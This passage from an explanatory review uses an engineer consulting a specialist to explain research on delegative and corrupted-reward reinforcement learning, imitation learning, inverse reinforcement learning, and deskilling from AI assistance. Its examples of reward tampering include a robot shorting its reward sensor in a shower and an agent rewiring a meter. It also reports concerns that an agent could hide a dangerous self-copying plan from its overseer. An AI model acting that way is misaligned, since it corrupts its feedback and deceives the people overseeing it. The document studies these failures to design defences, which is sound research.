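Checks chosen at random work best against an expert who is often wrong. If the engineer checks a random share p of his answers, she will catch at least one of k false answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a rate of 10%, she has a 90% chance of catching at least one of 22 false answers, but only a 10% chance of catching a single false answer saved for the most important decision. She should therefore check every high-stakes answer and a sample of the rest. The sample should be random because an expert who could predict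 it could be honest whenever a check was due. The threat of a check may deter a specialist with a reputation to lose, but not a stranger who has taken over his phone.

### Learning to keep out of corrupt states

An agent can also try to prevent corruption instead of detecting it afterwards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) divides the possible states of the world into corrupt and uncorrupt ones. In corrupt states, the expert's behaviour and the reward signal are no longer reliable. The agent is the delegating learner described earlier, which hands a step to the expert when its hypotheses disagree about whether the expert might take an action.

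Let U be the set of uncorrupt states, π(a given s) the probability that the expert takes act a in state s, and T(U given s, a) the probability that this act leads to a state in U. The agent starts in U, and Kosoy assumes that four conditions hold for every s in U:

1. The expert never causes corruption. If π(a given s) > 0, then T(U given s, a) = 1.
2. He never gives up long-run value. If π(a given s) > 0, then a is in A₀(s).
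3. He sometimes takes a very good act. For some a in A₁(s), π(a given s) > ε.
4. Avoiding corruption costs almost nothing. For some a in A₂(s), T(U given s, a) = 1.

A₀, A₁ and A₂ are increasingly strict sets of good acts. If the agent's horizon is H steps, an act in A₀ may waste an hour, which loses about 1/H of the total value, but it can't do lasting damage. An act in A₁ may not even waste the hour, and A₂ also excludes losses of about 1/H². (Formally, one writes an act's value as a series in powers of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. A₀ contains the acts with the largest first term, A₁ those in A₀ with the largest second term, and A₂ those in A₁ with the largest third term.)

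Any two of the agent's hypotheses, j and k, must also agree about the reward after history h if both count the resulting state as uncorrupt, so r_j(h) = r_k(h). The agent can therefore rely on the rewards it sees in uncorrupt states, although it may not know at first which states those are.

With these assumptions, the learning method needs only one change. In each hypothesis, a single inescapable state with zero reward replaces all the corrupt states. The agent then avoids corruption as it avoids any other trap. Because of the fourth condition, this substitution barely lowers the best achievable payoff, so regret still grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4).

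Suppose the agent could rewire the meter that records a machine's output, after which the meter would show the maximum every hour. The rewiring would either fix a faulty meter, in which case the specialist does it 10% of the time, or break a working one, in which case he never does it. The agent cannot find out which by trying it, since the meter would show the maximum either way, but it can learn by watching the specialist. If it starts with even odds and he leaves the meter alone for 20 delegated hours, the odds that rewiring is a repair fall to about 0.12 to 1. The agent can gather this evidence before anything has gone wrong, while his behaviour is still informative.

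#### If the agent cannot see the reward

In the earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the expert knows the reward, so the agent has to infer from his behaviour what is worth doing. He must therefore meet a higher standard. In any situation,

probability of act a ≤ e^(−β × value lost by a) × probability of his most likely act

where β measures how rational he is and must grow faster than H^(2/3). Suppose H is a million steps and β is 10,000. He must then be at least 22,000 times less likely to take an act that loses a thousandth of all future value than to take his favourite act. But he may waste a single step almost as often as he uses one well.

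The essay also assumes that the agent could avoid corruption for much longer than its horizon while losing almost nothing. The expert must be extremely averse to corruption, acting as if the agent would do the worst possible thing forever afterwards. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, because by the time corruption occurs, the agent might know enough to notice it and manage without the expert. A short follow-up, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, replaces this assumption with a more general one that allows for partial corruption. The new assumption covers, for example, the simple case of an expert whom the agent can corrupt only by an act that the expert would never take himself.

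### When the expert cannot prevent every catastrophe

The conditions on the expert assume that he can already avoid any catastrophe. Kosoy concedes that this is unrealistic for humans, and it excludes the cases where they most need help. If a boiler might explode at any moment, every delay loses some long-run value, so the expert would have to take the best route to safety himself.

Later in 2017, Kosoy relaxed the requirement by dividing the uncorrupt states into safe and dangerous ones. The expert still has to avoid lasting damage in safe states. In dangerous states, there may be a probability of about δ per step that a catastrophe happens whatever he does, and a similar probability that he causes one or lets corruption in. Let τ be the expected number of steps that the best policy needs to reach safety. If τ is much shorter than H, and δ is much larger than 1/H, the agent's regret as a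 share of the total value is at most proportional to

δ × τ^(1/4) × H^(3/4)

To adapt an example of Kosoy's, suppose a boiler has 30 valves, each open or shut, and only one combination makes it safe. The specialist can recognise that combination but can only search for it at random, which would take about a billion steps. If the risk of an explosion is 1 in 24 million per step, the boiler will almost certainly explode first. An agent with a shortlist of ten combinations could try each in turn, setting the valves and then delegating to the specialist to see whether he confirms it. If that took 1,000 steps, the risk would be about 1 in 24,000. The agent succeeds because it has a shortlist and the specialist can judge a proposal that he could not have found.

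The formal guarantee is much weaker than this suggests. Kosoy lets the horizon grow as n^6, where n is the number of valves, and the risk per step shrink as n^(−5), so the bound on regret falls only as n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the bound is 43% of everything at stake with 30 valves, and reaching 1% would take 100 million valves.

### Corrupted reward signals

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) studies agents that learn from rewards without an expert to watch. In each state, the reward the agent observes may differ from the true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

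They prove that if the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose the engineer can run only one of two machines at a time, and their meters always show 1 for the old machine and 0 for the new one. The meters may be right, or both may show the opposite of the true value. However she divides 100 hours between the machines, at least 50 hours are worthless in one of these two cases, and she can't learn from further readings which case is true.

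Limiting the corruption to a few states may not help, even if good states are plentiful and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which an agent that treats the signal only as evidence of the true reward does as badly as one that maximises the signal. The first agent cannot tell which states are corrupt, so it comes to prefer some observed value, and the state showing that value may be corrupt.

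#### Checking one reading against another

The agent can do better if it can also observe a state's reward from outside that state. Suppose there are two machines and two gauges, at most one of which is faulty. If each gauge reads only its own machine, and they show 0 and 1, the true values could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If each gauge reads both machines, and both show 0 for the first and 1 for the second, those values must be correct, because otherwise both gauges would be faulty.

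If at most q sources are corrupt, the agent can find the truth by taking a majority vote among more than 2q sources. A single source that it knows to be safe would also be enough. If the engineer were sure that no more than two of five specialists were corrupt, she could ask all five for a second opinion and accept the majority view. But the proof assumes that honest sources never err, and a single falsified sensor could corrupt all five opinions.

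Watching a person's behaviour is not always an independent check. In an example from *CIRL Wireheading*, a supervisor tries to leave a corrupt state, but the agent misperceives the action and concludes that the supervisor prefers to be there.

If no cross-check is available, the agent can choose at random among states with a high observed reward instead of picking the highest. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, while the best uncorrupted tiles were worth 0.9. A standard learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.01. Agents that chose at random among the high-reward tiles averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, although their results varied widely from run to run. The method works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

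#### Spotting the false reading

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, detect corrupt states by assuming that true rewards change gradually. They assume that the true rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between them, and that corrupt states break this rule more badly than uncorrupted ones. The top row of one of their test grids shows rewards of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 11, with neighbouring tiles one unit apart. The 11 breaks the rule twice, because it differs by 4 from the 7, one unit away, and by 3 from the 8, two units away. Their algorithm removes the state that breaks the rule most and repeats until no violations remain. Once the 11 is removed, the other rewards in the row are consistent and imply that the last tile is worth at least 6, which is its true value.

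In two such grids, an agent that trusted the readings collected an apparent reward of 73, but its true reward was 48. An agent using the detection algorithm earned a true reward of 64, the same as one that saw the true rewards, but needed about twice as much training. The researchers supplied the measure of distance, and a subtler false reading could pass the test. For example, if the last tile had shown 8 instead of 11, that row would have satisfied the rule.

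#### If an adversary controls only some of the readings

Later work considers an adversary who can falsify a small share, ε, of the rewards an agent observes. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) shows that an algorithm can keep the extra error within a bound proportional to √ε, so reducing the share from 4% to 1% halves the bound. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) extends the approach to rewards that occasionally take extreme values even without an adversary. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also allows the adversary to falsify what the agent observes about the next state.

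In the 2025 and 2026 models, the adversary chooses the false reading, but can give one only at random times. Most readings of every state therefore remain honest, and an agent that collects enough of them can work out the truth. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a corrupt state gives the same misleading reading every time, so collecting more readings doesn't help. The 2025 and 2026 results also offer little protection against someone who can wait to lie until the one decision that would cost the engineer 150.

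### Objections to Kosoy's approach

In online discussions of Kosoy's work, critics questioned whether it is realistic to divide states into corrupt and uncorrupt ones, since an expert's judgment may slip gradually and nobody avoids every step in that direction. Kosoy agreed that the model is extremely simplified but considered it progress, and suggested limiting how far the agent's behaviour may depart from the expert's. For example, the agent could be limited to being at most ten times as likely as the expert to take any act in a given situation. If the expert had a one-in-a-million chance of causing corruption there, the agent's chance would be at most 1 in 100,000. The limit would also restrict improvement, because if the expert took an excellent act only 1% of the time, the agent could take it at most 10% of the time. The agent might also still reach situations riskier than those the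 expert usually faces.

Another objection was that the expert may not understand what the agent is doing. He might approve each step in building a complicated device without realising that it will copy itself out of control. Kosoy answers that the expert should keep a diary and write down the reasoning for any complicated plan before acting on it. The agent would then have to explain its own plans in the same way, using explanations the expert could have written. Kosoy acknowledges that this is not enough, because the agent could record only the arguments for a plan, and proposes adding some form of debate. Asked whether the approach does anything that a human reviewing every action could not, Kosoy replied that the current version more or less does the same thing with fewer resources.

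Critics also raised the familiar objection that the approach works only if the agent already has the right hypotheses. Kosoy replied that any system capable enough to cause or prevent a disaster must already have detailed models of the world, including the people in it, so modelling the expert as well would not be much harder. One critic doubted this because they expected many more hypotheses to support capable behaviour than to support behaviour that is both capable and safe.

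Kosoy's reply makes it plausible that a capable agent could represent the right hypothesis, but not that it would do so. An agent could perfectly predict a sound meter's readings without considering that someone might rewire the meter, because that possibility doesn't affect the readings until someone does.

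## Choosing between learning the expert's skill and relying on advice

If the engineer could judge vibrations as well as the specialist, it would matter less whether someone had bribed him or taken over his phone. His advice covers only one machine, but with his skill she could judge others herself. When she calls him, she benefits from everything he knows that day, but she pays a fee each time. Learning takes effort only once, but what she learns can go out of date, and she may pick up his bad habits. If he was already corrupted when he taught her, she will keep making the mistakes he taught her after he has gone.

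### When learning pays for itself

Suppose the specialist is right 90% of the time and charges 8 per machine. In the repair case, his advice is worth 23.5 before the fee and 15.5 after it. Suppose also that the engineer could learn to be right 80% of the time, which is worth 17. She would then gain 1.5 per machine by relying on herself, even though he is the better judge. If learning costs her 300 in time and lost output, it pays for itself after 200 machines. In general,

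machines needed = cost of learning / (value of the skill − value of advice + fee)

The result is sensitive to small changes, because the skill and the advice are worth nearly the same.

| What changes | Gain per machine from the skill | Machines needed to recover 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 200 |
| The fee rises to 20 | 13.5 | 22 |
| The fee falls to 6 | −0.5 | Never pays |
| She learns to be right 85% of the time | 4.75 | 63 |
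| She learns to be right only 75% of the time | −1.75 | Never pays |
| She can't reach the specialist for one machine in ten | 3.05 | 98 |

The skill also has to last long enough. If each new machine has a 1% chance of having a design that makes her skill obsolete, the skill will last about 100 machines on average and earn back only 150. The specialist has to keep up with new designs too, but he can spread that effort over many clients.

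After learning, she can still call him when his opinion is worth more than the fee. If their errors are independent, his opinion is worth 10.3 to her when she thinks the bearing is failing and 4.2 when she thinks it is sound, so with a fee of 8 she should call him only when she thinks it is failing. This raises her average payoff to 17.9 and reduces the number of machines needed from 200 to about 127. But someone who learns from an expert tends to share his errors. If she makes all his mistakes and some random ones of her own, the number needed is about 148.

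### How small errors grow

The simplest way to learn from an expert, which computer scientists call behavioural cloning, is to record what he does in each situation and fit a rule to the records. The rule may work well in the recorded situations but badly everywhere else.

Suppose the engineer has to adjust a machine once a minute. The specialist always kept it at a normal temperature, so she has never seen him deal with an overheated one. She copies him well, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip at each adjustment. But a slip makes the machine overheat, and from then on she gets every adjustment wrong. Over 100 adjustments, she can expect about 4.9 wrong ones, and over 200, about 18.8. Doubling the number of adjustments nearly quadruples the number of errors. If she knew how to recover at once, she could expect 0.1 wrong adjustments over 100 and 0.2 over 200.

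In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind. If a learner errs at a rate of ε in the situations the expert visits, its loss over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². A year later, with Geoffrey Gordon, they proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The learner acts on its current rule and records the situations it reaches.
2. The expert says what he would have done in each of them.
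3. The learner adds his answers to its earlier records, fits a new rule and starts again.

The engineer would overheat a machine under supervision and learn how to cool it. If a single mistake adds at most a fixed amount to the loss when the learner acts as the expert would afterward, the total loss then grows only in proportion to T. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that this bound assumes the learner can achieve a low error rate in the situations it visits, and that it does not guarantee good results from limited data.

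#### Is copying really so bad?

Recent theory is more favourable to behavioural cloning. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) describes an analysis in which the learner chooses among B possible policies, including the expert's, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. After N complete demonstrations, the loss is at most roughly R × ln B / N, where R is the most a learner can earn in one attempt. This is consistent with the older bound, which took the error rate as given. If the engineer watches the same number of shifts but each is longer, she sees more examples, so her error rate per adjustment should fall.

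The same analysis shows that if the expert charges by the demonstration, no method of asking questions can improve on copying in general. Li and Zhang therefore count the cost by the step. Their learner, a variant of DAgger, acts through an attempt and then asks about only one of the situations it met, chosen at random. Let H be the number of steps in an attempt, μ the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and C the price of a question relative to one recorded step. For the price of N questions, the bounds on the loss are roughly

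copying: R × H × ln B / (C × N)
asking: μ × H × ln B / N

Asking has the better guarantee if C is less than R/μ. If a shift can earn 100 (R) and a wrong adjustment loses at most 2 (μ), a question can cost up to 50 times as much as a recorded step. But if one wrong adjustment can wreck the machine at the start of a shift, μ is also 100, and asking has the better guarantee only if a question costs less than a recorded step.

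In tests on four simulated robots, the questioning learner often needed far fewer of the expert's answers than the copier to perform equally well. On several tasks it did at least as well with half as many answers, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Li and Zhang also study a learner that starts from recorded demonstrations and then asks questions. Its guarantee is not much worse than that for either source alone, and in one constructed example it needs much less help than a learner using only one source.

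### Asking only about the hard steps

Choosing a situation at random can waste a question on something the learner already knows. With ThriftyDAgger, a method that *Physical AI* describes, the learner instead asks for help when several trained copies of it disagree, which suggests that the situation is new, or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. The method depends on accurate estimates of both novelty and success, but a learner can be confident when it shouldn't be, as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin shows.

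Experts can also make random errors, which are a particular problem for anyone who learns only by watching. If a specialist takes the right step 80% of the time, only about 1% of their 20-step demonstrations will contain no errors, so the learner may rarely see how to finish a job that has gone well. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves that with an expert like this, the number of examples needed to learn from demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A learner that asks questions as it acts can avoid this.

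Their learner estimates how likely the expert is to recommend each action, and uses his past answers to calculate how far off that estimate could be. It asks him only if the error could change which action he is most likely to recommend. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the specialist would say "stop" and a 30% chance that he would say "continue". If each figure could be off by at most 10 points, "stop" must still be more likely, so the learner doesn't ask. If each could be off by 25 points, "continue" could be more likely, so it asks.

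The number of questions depends on how clear the expert's preferences are. If he always favours one action by a margin of at least ε, the learner's total regret and number of questions have upper limits that hardly grow with the number of decisions, at least for simple classes of policy. The limit on questions grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the margin can quadruple it. Close calls weaken the guarantee only if they occur in situations the expert would have reached had he made no errors, not in those the learner reaches only through its own choices. Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to several experts with different strengths, none of whom has to be good at the whole task. Like the earlier guarantees of self-sufficiency, all these results limit how often the learner has to ask, but they do not make its first mistakes safe.

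### Experts who see what the learner cannot

Even a perfect record of the expert's actions can mislead a learner who lacks his information. Suppose the specialist can always identify failing bearings from an oil analysis that the engineer never sees. He repairs 30% of the machines and earns 30 per machine on average. The machines all look alike to her, so the closest she can come to copying him is to repair 30% of them at random. She then loses 1.5 per machine on average, but would lose nothing if she repaired none.

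*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calls this difference between the expert's policy and the learner's copy the imitation gap. The paper proves that a perfect imitator averages the expert's behaviour over all the situations it cannot tell apart.

Their main example has several doors. The first hides a reward of 1 and opens only with a fixed code, which the learner has to discover by trial and error. The others are unlocked. One of them hides a reward of 2 and the rest a penalty of 2, and their positions change each time. The expert knows where the 2 is and goes straight to it. A learner who copies him doesn't know, and so picks an unlocked door at random. With four doors in total, this loses 2/3 on average, and with ten it loses about 1.6. The learner should have ignored the expert, who never uses the code, and worked on discovering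 it.

The same problem can make a learner wander back and forth. Suppose a goal lies at one end of a corridor, and only the expert can see which end. A sensible learner would walk to one end and turn back if the goal was not there. But the expert goes left half the time and right half the time, so a learner that imitates the expert picks a direction at random at every step. If each end is 50 steps away and the learner can see one step ahead, walking straight brings an end into view after 49 steps, while the imitator needs about 2,400 steps on average.

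#### Deciding when to disobey

A common remedy is to copy the expert first and then improve by trial and error. With the doors, this is worse than starting from nothing, because the learner must first unlearn the habit of choosing unlocked doors. The researchers' own method, ADVISOR, decides separately for each situation whether to copy. It trains an extra imitator that has only the learner's information, and measures the distance d between this imitator's prediction and what the expert does. The learner then minimises

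w × (error in copying the expert) + (1 − w) × (loss from trial and error), where w = e^(−α × d)

The learner copies the expert when the extra imitator can predict him confidently, because d is then close to 0. Otherwise, the learner relies mainly on the rewards it receives. With four doors, the imitator gives each unlocked door a probability of 1/3, so d is ln 3, or about 1.1. With α set at 4, the expert's choice gets a weight of 1/81.

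Weihs and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks, from small grids to simulated homes. ADVISOR did better than copying alone, trial and error alone, and methods that combined the two in sequence or in parallel. It could also succeed when part of the expert's guidance was corrupted. But it needs a reward signal and many chances to fail, which an engineer with real machines may not have.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) includes the case of a learner who has only recordings of an expert, when hidden factors have influenced what the recordings show. This learner can't question the expert or practise in the environment. The engineer has more options: she can ask the specialist what he would do if he had only her gauges, buy the oil analysis, or keep paying for his advice. The imitation gap doesn't affect advice in the same way, because his answer about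 a machine already reflects what he saw in its oil.

### Learning what the expert wants

An agent can also infer an expert's goals from his actions and then work out for itself how to achieve them. In this approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the goals that would best explain what the expert did, much as Milli and colleagues' agent inferred goals from orders.

Suppose a service visit costs 100 and prevents a breakdown, and the specialist orders one whenever the chance of a breakdown exceeds 1/3. If he is choosing sensibly, a breakdown must cost about 300. Now someone offers the engineer a sensor for 20 that would cut the chance of a breakdown from 30% to 10%. If she had only learned to copy the specialist's actions, she would do nothing, since 30% is below his threshold, and her expected loss would be 90. If she had inferred his goals, she would buy the sensor,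 and her expected total cost would be 50. Inferring his goals therefore lets her do better than he did by using an option he never had.

This method has its own weakness, because different combinations of goals and mistakes can produce the same behaviour. Perhaps a breakdown costs only 200, but the specialist overestimates every risk by half. He would still order a visit whenever the true chance of a breakdown exceeded 1/3. An engineer who assumed he was rational would infer that a breakdown costs 300, so at a 40% risk she would spend 100 on a visit to prevent an expected loss of only 80. She cannot tell which explanation is right without separate evidence about his errors or the cost of breakdowns.

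Copying can also preserve knowledge that is lost when the learner only infers the expert's goals. If the specialist never opens a hot casing, an engineer who copies him won't either, even if she doesn't know why. An engineer who has inferred only that he wants machines back in service quickly may open a hot casing to save time. Inferring goals is therefore most useful when the learner can check results and has options the expert lacked. Copying is safer when the expert's habits may reflect dangers the learner doesn't understand.

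### Does relying on advice erode skill?

The break-even calculation assumed that the engineer's own ability stays the same while she relies on advice. If it declines, each call leaves her less able to solve problems when nobody answers, an effect the calculation omitted. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse decisions after help ends than one would have made without ever having had it. Deskilling is hard to measure because people may also improve or decline for other reasons.

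#### Evidence from colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 procedures.

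The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. It is unclear whether the later patients without AI were chosen at random, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate would be expected to rise. The fall in the average number of adenomas found per patient was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

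*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The study counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
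| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the doctors no longer had AI, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before AI, but this does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, so they might have improved more without AI.

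The two studies may also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that covers the Polish study but not the Norwegian one, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such harm is. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later had better quality measures.

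#### Evidence from people learning something new

In a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those who practised without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the AI that tutored students instead of simply answering largely removed the harm.

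*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people solved fraction or reading problems with or without GPT-5, then continued without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers worked on two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, then took a quiz. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay. The table shows average scores on the tests that followed, all taken without AI.

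| Task | Had used AI or could use it | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |
| Programming library | 50% | 67% |
| Technical topic, same day | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Technical topic, a week later | 53.9% | 50.0% |

The first fractions result probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, and AI could have helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before any help, and found a much smaller difference. In all three experiments, participants used AI only briefly and took the test immediately afterward, so the results provide little evidence about lasting harm. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers.

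The programmers learned less with AI and saved little time. They took about 23 minutes with it and 25 without, which is not a significant difference, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work.

How people used the help may explain why the undergraduates gained when others lost. Contractor and Reyes found that 61% of the students who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. In the second fractions experiment, 61% mainly asked for answers. Those students scored 65% afterwards, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for people who never had AI. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using AI. In the three that involved more independent thought, average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%, and in the other three they ranged from 24% to 39%. But as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects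 on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, such experiments assign access to AI at random and let people choose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

#### A fee can protect learning

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points people lost by asking for help. Their 124 participants put six objects in order by following logical clues, and some could ask to see the position of one object. A correct solution earned 1 point, and each request deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

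| Condition | Average requests | Improvement in unaided speed (correct objects per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The pattern suggests that a fee encourages people to practise, but the evidence is weak because differences this large could easily arise by chance. In a further analysis, Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more. After accounting for this, the number of requests made no clear difference. If the same holds for the engineer, she could write down her own verdict before each call and so keep learning while she consults.

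Better advice can make practice rarer. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who are less skilled than an AI system and learn by staying involved in its task. If the AI functions with probability π, the largest share of the skill gap that a worker can close in one period is proportional to π(1 − π). This is 0.25 when the AI works half the time and about 0.01 when it works 99% of the time, so a worker backing up a very reliable AI is needed less often but is also less prepared. In a related model, *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people rely more on either themselves or the AI, depending on which has performed better, and skills they don't use decay. Their eventual skill can then depend on how skilled they were at the start. These are models rather than measurements, but they give the engineer a reason to practise before she needs the skill, especially if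 the specialist is sometimes out of reach.

### When everybody copies

A skill also affects other people, because they can copy it. Copying is easier than finding things out for oneself, so it should spread. But in a 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, its spread leaves the population no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

Suppose the right way to maintain a machine earns 1 per season and any other way earns nothing. Each season, a new way has a 10% chance of becoming the right one. Engineers who experiment always find the right way, at a cost of 0.4, so they net 0.6. The others copy a random engineer from the season before, at no cost.

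| Share who copy | Payoff from copying | Payoff from experimenting | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 83% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The first copiers do well because nearly everyone they copy has just experimented. As copying spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, whose methods may be several seasons out of date. Copying remains attractive until 83% of engineers do it, and by then the average payoff has fallen back to 0.6.

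The paradox depends on people either always copying or always experimenting. In 1995, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that copying can raise the average if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. In 2007, Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed a simple strategy of this kind, critical social learning, in which people copy first and experiment only if the copied method doesn't work.

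If every engineer in the example does this and can tell whether a method works without losing any payoff, each experiments in only 10% of seasons and averages a payoff of 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.96. Even if engineers notice only half of the failures, the average is about 0.87. An engineer who learns the specialist's method should therefore keep opening some machines to check it, and go back to experimenting or asking when it starts to fail.
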